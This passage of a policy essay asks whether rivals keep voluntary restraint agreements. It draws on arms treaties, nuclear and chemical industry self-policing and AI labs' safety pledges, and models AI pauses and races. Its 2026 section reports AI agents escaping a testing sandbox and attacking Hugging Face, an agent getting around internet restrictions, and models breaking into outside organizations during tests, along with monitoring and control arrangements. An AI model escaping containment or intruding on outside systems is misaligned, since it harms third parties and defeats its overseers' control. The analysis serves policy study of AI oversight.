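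A change in the military value of the banned weapons fits more of the cases. Tactical nuclear weapons had become a burden by 1991. The Soviet military wanted tests in 1961, Japan wanted a fleet to match its ambitions in Asia, and China's missiles made the INF Treaty less attractive to both members. This explanation is circular, though, if the only evidence that a government valued a weapon is that it broke an agreement to get it. The moratorium and the 1991 withdrawals are the strongest examples because there is independent evidence for both. The Soviets spent months preparing at their test sites, and the American military itself proposed deeper cuts.

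Countries outside a treaty mattered when they were strong enough to change what its members needed. French and Chinese tests did not end the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, because neither country could overtake the superpowers by testing. China's missile force was a more serious problem for the INF Treaty, since it threatened American bases in Asia. China was a weaker reason for letting New START expire, because it has so few warheads, but the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030.

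### When a new leader inherits the promise

New leaders often decide when an agreement ends, even if the pressure on it began earlier. Obama accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty but stayed in it. Trump made much the same accusation and withdrew, though by then Russia had begun to deploy the missile in dispute. New START was close to expiring when Trump's first term ended, and Biden extended it within weeks of taking office. In Japan, assassinations and purges over several years shifted power to opponents of the naval limits.

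An agreement can break down even when the same leader stays in power. Khrushchev was in charge when the Soviet Union joined the moratorium and when it resumed testing. Putin agreed to extend New START in 2021 and suspended Russia's participation two years later, during the war in Ukraine. Pledges can also survive a change of leader, as they did when Yeltsin adopted Gorbachev's.

Doubt about a future leader can weaken an agreement before anyone leaves it. Suppose each country in the repeated version of Gan's game values next year's payoff at 0.9 times this year's, and every year there is some chance of a new government that will restart the race whatever the other side has done. If each country sees cheating immediately, this chance would have to exceed 65 per cent a year to make cheating worthwhile. If cheating can stay hidden for four years, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. An election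 every four years with an even chance of producing such a government amounts to about 16 per cent a year, just below that threshold.

### What the surviving agreements can't tell us

States mostly sign agreements that require what they already intend to do, so the history of signed agreements makes restraint look easier than it is. Downs and colleagues identified this selection problem in treaties generally, and it affects several of these cases. Nixon had given up biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and Chinese hacking was falling before Xi made his promise. When New START took effect, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the limit it had seven years to meet.

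Suppose governments consider 50 agreements. Ten require only restraint they would show anyway, while the other 40 would tempt them to cheat. They sign all ten easy agreements and the ten most promising hard ones. If every easy agreement holds and half of the hard ones do, 15 of the 20 succeed. A government that used this 75 per cent success rate to judge a demanding AI pause would be too optimistic, because even the most promising hard agreements held only half the time, and the 30 that nobody signed would probably have done worse.

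Selection can also make inspections look less useful than they are, because governments ask for inspectors when they expect a strong temptation to cheat and do without them when they expect little. New START had inspectors and has expired, while the tactical withdrawals had none and largely went ahead, but this does not mean New START would have done as well without inspections.

Secret violations distort the history too. A historian who counted compliance in 1978 would have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

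The most useful precedents are therefore agreements that required governments to give up something they wanted, and the best examples are the Washington treaty and the INF Treaty. Both covered large weapons that rivals could count, and each kept its main limits in force for more than a decade. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give some reason to think that rivals can accept demanding limits when they can check compliance.

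### Where AI differs from ships and missiles

During the pause in battleship building, shipyards and armour makers lost orders and skilled workers, so a country that wanted to restart needed time to rebuild its industry. In Gan's model of an AI pause, developers keep adding chips, so a secret restart becomes faster every month. The United States needed almost eight months to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere after the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium. In Gan's example, a response that slow would come too late by month 18 of the pause.

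The United States also still had a powerful nuclear force after the Soviet breach. A breakout in AI might leave the other side with nothing that could deter the winner, though critics doubt that any lead in AI would be that decisive. If they are right, AI would be closer to the nuclear cases, and a late response would still have some value.

A trained AI model is also easier to copy than a weapon such as a battleship. A thief who steals a model can use it as soon as he has enough chips to run it, whereas a spy who stole a battleship's plans still needed a shipyard and several years to build the ship. One successful theft of a model could therefore undo years of restraint.

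When the Washington treaty limited battleships, navies turned to cruisers, and AI developers could get around a limit in similar ways. If an agreement capped only the computing power used to train a model, developers could improve their algorithms or use more computing power when the model runs. Naval designers could predict what an extra 1,000 tons would add to a ship, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a limit that seems adequate when governments sign it may be out of date within months.

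Much AI development also takes place in private companies. Governments owned the warships and missiles they agreed to limit, but a government that promised an AI pause would have to control companies with their own reasons to race.

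## When have competing firms kept voluntary promises?

Competing firms have kept voluntary promises when one firm's failure could ruin the others and they had a way to detect and punish such failures. The chemical and nuclear industries both promised to police themselves after notorious accidents, but only the nuclear operators gave their inspectors real power.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies were already unpopular, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between them. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members.

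The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but did not say by how much. Each member graded its own progress, and the association expelled none for falling short during the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

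King and Lenox used the releases of 246 toxic chemicals that facilities had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally release. A facility's relative emissions were the difference between this estimate and its actual releases, and a firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size.

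Members had higher relative emissions than non-members when the programme began, and they tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. Members' relative emissions then improved more slowly than those of non-members. This difference in pace was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade. After 1989, non-members improved faster than before, but members did not. The results therefore provide no evidence that membership helped, though they do not prove that it did harm.

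King and Lenox blame adverse selection and free riding. Adverse selection means that an agreement attracts the least desirable members. A firm with a bad record gains most from joining, because membership makes it look like everyone else. Free riding occurs because a member shares in the industry's better reputation whether or not it spends anything on cleaner production.

The evidence for free riding is stronger. Dirty firms may have joined because they had the most to learn, and King and Lenox found no sign that more of them joined later or that clean firms left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. But an association that wants to protect its members' reputation can change public opinion instead of cutting pollution, and it has little reason to expose members that do nothing.

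### When outsiders checked

From 2005, Responsible Care stopped letting members grade themselves and required each one to obtain certification from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after this change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

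A likely reason is that auditors can check only what the rules require. If a code requires a waste-reduction programme but sets no target, a firm can pass its audit without reducing much waste. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties that require little.

Before certification began, the programme may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. These estimates try to correct for which firms chose to join. A firm suffers much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its emissions, so Responsible Care may have helped firms do things that were already in their interest.

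### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the Three Mile Island accident made utilities see unsafe operators as a threat to the whole industry, because another meltdown anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors also have to contribute.

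Suppose a utility can save $10 million a year by neglecting maintenance, which raises its yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost that utility $6 billion and each of 25 others $1 billion. Neglect adds $6 million a year to the utility's own expected losses, so it still gains $4 million, while the other utilities' expected losses rise by a total of $25 million.

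Shared exposure gives the other 25 utilities a reason to inspect the careless one, though it doesn't make that utility any more careful. If inspectors were sure to find the neglect, any penalty above $4 million would change its behaviour. But no single utility would spend more than $1 million on inspection, so they have to share the cost. INPO charges its members according to how many reactors they own. Its 2010 budget of $99 million came to just under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

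The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from utilities other than the one under inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

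Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of plants had a 1, the top grade, and INPO congratulated them at a dinner for the whole conference.

Poor grades also cost money. The utilities' mutual insurance company, which covers damage to their own plants, sees the grades and charges the best plants less. The insurer also requires any utility that leaves INPO to show that it has arranged equally good oversight. No utility had ever left. So a utility could not easily save money by staying out while the others paid for inspections.

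### The regulator behind INPO

INPO has no legal power over the utilities, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant down. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The response from the plant's operator did not satisfy the inspectors. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel convened by INPO harshly criticized the operator's plan to reopen. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, at least three years after the first warning.

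The National Commission also described self-policing without such a regulator. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. After Bear Stearns and others badly misjudged their mortgage investments, the SEC's chairman ended the programme four years after it began and called it "fundamentally flawed".

INPO depends on secrecy as well as pressure. Its officials told GAO, the congressional auditor, that publishing INPO's evaluations would make plant employees less candid and utilities more defensive (*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so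 the public did not receive the warning.

Nuclear plants became safer on several measures after INPO's founding, and they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. The National Commission thought INPO had helped, but nobody can say how much. Every US nuclear utility belonged, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Pressure from the NRC and fear of another meltdown also gave utilities reasons to improve safety.

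INPO also failed to prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten into the top of the reactor vessel for several years before it was discovered in 2002. In a confidential report that was later leaked, INPO warned that the root cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be a broader problem in the industry (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). The regulator, the NRC, did no better, rating Davis-Besse among the country's best plants on the same day it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety margins, according to *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016).

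### The banks that left one by one

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with the support of the United Nations. Its members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Nearly 150 banks belonged at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). A bank could leave at any time without penalty.

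Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed by early January. Canada's biggest banks left next. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the rule that tied their targets to 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC left in July and Barclays in August. The alliance suspended its work at the end of August, and its members voted on 3 October to close it.

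Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) noted that some US lawmakers had claimed membership broke antitrust law. This threat alone cannot explain when the banks left, because attorneys general in 19 states had started investigating the big American banks in October 2022, and those banks stayed for two more years. The election made it more likely that a hostile government would act on such claims. It also made a climate pledge less useful, because banks could expect weaker climate policy and more demand for oil and gas loans. Both changes came at once, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

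The departures gave other banks a reason to leave. Suppose an alliance has ten banks, and each gains 0.3 for every bank that belongs, or 3 in total. The burden of membership is 2 for seven of the banks and 1 for the other three, so all ten stay. Political pressure then raises the burden to 3.5 for four of the seven, and they leave. With six members left, each gains only 1.8, so the three banks with a burden of 2 leave as well. The last three then gain only 0.9 each, which is less than their burden of 1, so they also leave. Pressure on four banks has emptied the alliance, although nothing changed for the other six except the number of members.

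Barclays gave roughly this reason when it left, saying that the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work after most global banks had left. Departures from the ten-party pact described earlier stopped at three members, but the bank alliance had no such stopping point, because much of its value to a bank came from having the other large banks as members.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for investment firms, survived by loosening its requirements. It suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it stopped requiring members to commit to net-zero portfolios by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). Individual banks and investors can still keep their own targets, so what happened to these groups does not show that their members abandoned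 their climate plans.

### How long cartels last

Price-fixing cartels also have to keep agreements that no court will enforce. They harm the public by raising prices, so they are useful here only as evidence of how rivals watch and discipline one another.

The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year and others survived for more than ten. Cheating ended some of them, but new competitors and changes in the market caused more trouble, because members then had to renegotiate who would get what. Longer-lived cartels often had elaborate ways to monitor sales, as the railroad cartel did with its shipment figures.

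In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied international cartels that competition authorities had caught. Cartels were less likely to break up if their members had agreed in advance how to compensate one another when demand shifted. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, though retaliation may not have been the cause, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish. The study suggests that AI developers would need an agreed way to adjust their limits as the technology and their market shares changed.

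### Would AI developers police one another?

Frontier developers share some of the nuclear operators' exposure to one another's accidents. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, and a large enough one would harm every company directly. But chemical firms also suffered for one another's accidents, and Responsible Care was still ineffective. INPO also had inspectors who understood the plants, insurance that rewarded good grades and a regulator that could close the worst performers. Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) similarly finds that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial checks.

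AI developers also compete far more directly than nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies and regulated prices, so a careful utility did not lose customers to less careful ones. An AI company may lose customers within weeks if it delays a product, and may gain them when a rival has an accident. If each company in the earlier example lost $1 billion from new rules but gained $1.2 billion in business from the rival, it would have no financial reason to prevent the accident.

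The National Commission expected some of these difficulties in the oil industry. Oil companies were more varied than nuclear utilities, their technology kept changing, and they feared that inspectors would reveal their secrets to competitors. They also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. All four difficulties apply to AI. But there are fewer frontier developers than the 26 utilities that belonged to INPO, so each would have more reason to pay for inspections and could more easily notice if another stayed out.

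National borders also limit how much one company's accident threatens its competitors. Three Mile Island threatened American utilities because one government controlled all their licences. An accident at a Chinese AI developer might lead the Chinese government to restrict its own companies while American ones remained free to advance. It might even persuade the US government that American companies should move faster.

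The nuclear industry also had a warning. The accident at Three Mile Island frightened utilities into action without killing anyone, and they had time to inspect every plant before another accident. AI developers may get a similar warning, but they cannot count on surviving and learning from their first serious accident.

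## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments?

AI companies have kept many of their easier promises, such as publishing a safety policy or letting outsiders test a model. The hardest promise was to hold back any model they could not make safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since reserved the right to do less on safety if their rivals do.

AI companies can break a safety commitment in several ways. A company may miss a deadline by publishing a policy months late, or disclose too little for anyone to judge its conduct. It commits a substantive breach only if it does something it promised not to do, such as releasing a model without the safeguards its own policy required. Outsiders can usually detect lateness and weak disclosure from public documents, but evidence of a substantive breach tends to stay inside the company.

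### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangerous abilities, share what they learned about risks, protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can do, study harm to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

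The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released, and the September commitments covered only models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so a company could sign and have almost no obligations until it built a better model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight promises. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all scored at least 60 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent,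 and 11 companies scored zero on it.

These scores measure public evidence of compliance, which may differ greatly from compliance itself. A company that kept 80 per cent of its promises but documented only two-thirds of those would score 53 per cent, the same as a company that kept 53 per cent and documented them all. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, and a company that guards its models well may have good reason not to describe how. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

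High scores are also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments. OpenAI had already brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so promising external testing did not require it to do anything new. Downs and colleagues identified this problem of depth in treaties. The White House also created no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making such commitments, companies should report what they have done and what they changed as a result.

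### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which the company considered severe risks intolerable and explain how it would keep the risks from its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this.

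This promise went much further than those of 2023, since it could require a company to give up a valuable model regardless of what its rivals did. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them.

Several signatories missed the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months but published it after about six.

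Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published safety information only weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused it of breaking its Seoul promises, while Google maintained that it was meeting them. The case was mainly about late disclosure. A substantive breach would be harder to prove, because a company can avoid crossing its own threshold by defining it loosely or judging that a model falls just short.

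### Clauses that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on what safeguards dangerous models need. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

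Anthropic's October 2024 policy already contained a similar exception. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its model would then add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

These clauses resemble tit for tat, but OpenAI's doesn't require the company to restore its safeguards once the rival improves its own. It would also be a poor deterrent, because if OpenAI weakened its safeguards, much of the harm would fall on the public, and the careless rival would lose only part of its advantage.

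If two companies both made OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer, they could not repeatedly lower each other's safeguards, because neither may fall below the other. A careless third company could still lead both to lower theirs. If each of four rivals has a 10 per cent chance of triggering the clause in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 34 per cent. A promise that any rival can loosen therefore becomes less reliable as the number of rivals grows.

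### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models instead of setting fixed limits.

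Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the world would be less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. In Gan's basic game, too, a party does worse by holding back alone than by joining the race.

The argument against the change is that Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. A pledge that lapses whenever rivals are close offers no protection in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind because laboratories are then most tempted to cut safety. Anthropic also removed the limit as its models were becoming more capable, which is when a limit begins to constrain a company.

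Stopping alone would probably also do some good. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, one laboratory's restraint lowers the total risk, though by much less than a common rule would. But the model leaves out Anthropic's main argument, that a laboratory can make its rivals safer by staying at the frontier. Whether stopping alone would help depends on how much of Anthropic's safety research other developers use, and whether Anthropic needs the latest models to do that research.

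Anthropic announced the change openly, and it was not a defection from an agreement with its rivals if they had promised nothing in return. But Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which rule out developing a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A policy that lets Anthropic continue because it has no lead is hard to reconcile with that commitment, unless the policy also changes which risks count as intolerable.

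The new policy's condition about having a lead depends on where rivals stand rather than what they do, so the policy isn't strictly reciprocal either. Two evenly matched companies could both be willing to stop and still both continue, because neither has a lead. Amodei had said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. That was a true conditional offer, but it didn't oblige anyone to act. The change is best described as a company openly withdrawing from a unilateral promise while saying it would prefer a mutual one.

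### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the restricted environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, and slowed its wider development work.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of this training for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. In September it stopped much of its work with tool-using models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks over the summer after its own models broke into outside organizations during tests.

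Both companies thus showed that they can stop valuable work without an agreement. But each was responding mainly to its own failures, and a company that has lost control of its agents has strong reasons to fix them before continuing. Neither made its pause depend on what the other did. A few weeks of repairs are also much easier to accept than the long restraint a pacing agreement would require. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that either company would keep such an agreement.

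The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that July had asked for the means to slow down together. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they did not agree on what those means should be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred planning for it to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms before the government stepped in.

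### From an essay to an accord

Amodei offered a more detailed plan on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He first proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access similar to an employee's, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. The last step would extend cooperation to authoritarian governments.

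*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

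None of them promised a particular speed. Amodei also wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because unrestrained Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Under that limit, the size of a slowdown depends on an estimate of the lead. Nobody can make that estimate precisely, and every company has an interest in keeping it low.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

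- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for skills in hacking or in making biological and chemical weapons, and prevents them from entering computer systems without permission.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and corrects any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

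The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not adopt a single testing method or a common government-appointed auditor. The Accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. In this it resembles Responsible Care after 2005, which had outside auditors but no firm targets.

### What the companies had done by December

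Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was removed.

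This largely fulfils the September pledge, at least for one evaluator. Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA also mentions an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on.

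OpenAI did not present its own programme until 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and it offered less. It let in staff from METR and three other organizations, each to examine particular questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own safety tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

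Several safety researchers thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

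Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord but not Altman's pledge of 12 September. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role is close to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. By late November, OpenAI had delivered a useful pilot on weaker terms than Altman had pledged, but it could still keep the promise because he had set no date.

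The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Trump administration officials met the Accord's signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Early December was too soon to call any signatory in breach because the Accord's first deadlines had not yet passed.

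Courts cannot enforce these promises, but lawsuits may also produce evidence of whether companies kept them. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that a voluntary audit would leave out.

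### Would the Accord slow the race?

The Accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan uses his model of competing laboratories to examine the effect of this omission. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of new models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain, but laboratories that finish early are more likely to win a large commercial prize.

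Suppose one of three equal laboratories considers finishing a month later. The wait costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, which costs it about another 2.5 per cent. In return, its own system becomes safer, but that system accounts for only a third of the total danger. Slowing down therefore pays only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole race, by at least

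3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

If a common rule slowed all three laboratories together, none would fall behind the others, and each would benefit from the full reduction in danger. A month's delay would then be worth accepting if it reduced the cumulative hazard by just 0.25 per cent. With Gan's numbers, the laboratories finish in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under the common rule that is best for them.

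The Accord does not change the 8.25 per cent hurdle. Its audits might lead laboratories to do more or better safety research, but the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

| Situation | Computing power each laboratory spends on making AI more capable | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race, with 5% of computing power spent on safety | 50% | 75% |
| Race, with safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
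| Race, with 25% of computing power spent on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The model is unrealistic in the third row, where a laboratory spends 25 per cent of its computing power on safety and 75 per cent on capabilities, leaving none to serve customers. Gan's model allows this because revenue during the race does not count towards the laboratories' payoffs. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less, and audits might reduce the danger by more than the table shows. The model also leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a dangerous fault and persuades the company to stop.

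Gan assumed that racing laboratories would use half of their computing power for capabilities, then chose a value for a head start that would produce this behaviour. He did not estimate the strength of the competition from company data. The 75 per cent risk comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario. When he assumes a 25 per cent risk instead, the best common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, so coordination still helps, but far less.

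In the model, a voluntary promise to obey the common rule would fail because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. But each laboratory chooses one level of research for the whole race and never reacts to what the others do. The model therefore cannot show whether the threat of renewed racing could make laboratories keep the promise, as it can in a repeated game. The model's case against the Accord is narrower and more convincing, because the companies have not promised to slow down.

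### The law against slowing down together

American competition law makes such promises risky for companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

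A court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, because competitors would be agreeing to produce better models more slowly. Holland & Knight thinks that no safety argument is likely to save an agreement that a court treats as automatically illegal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. So even under the rule of reason, a company might struggle to argue that a lower risk of catastrophe makes up for weaker competition.

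Antitrust risk depends heavily on the form of the agreement. Companies face less risk if they invest jointly in safety research and each sets its own timetable. They can also admit evaluators without coordinating. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the rule of reason, but Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. Gan points out that even the signatories' regular meetings under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

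Antitrust law poses the least risk to the measures that do least to change the incentive to race. Companies that promise to share safety research are still free to speed up. A mutual limit on training could remove their reason to do so, but it carries the greatest legal risk. Because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements and not independent decisions, companies could try to avoid this risk by slowing down separately, each expecting the others to follow. But they would find it hard to monitor one another, and a court might infer an agreement from their public statements.

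Amodei accepts that the stronger forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. A waiver would solve the legal problem but would not make anyone keep the agreement. A law that set the same limit for every developer would solve the legal problem and bind them all, without the companies having to agree with one another.

### Who gains from a slower race?

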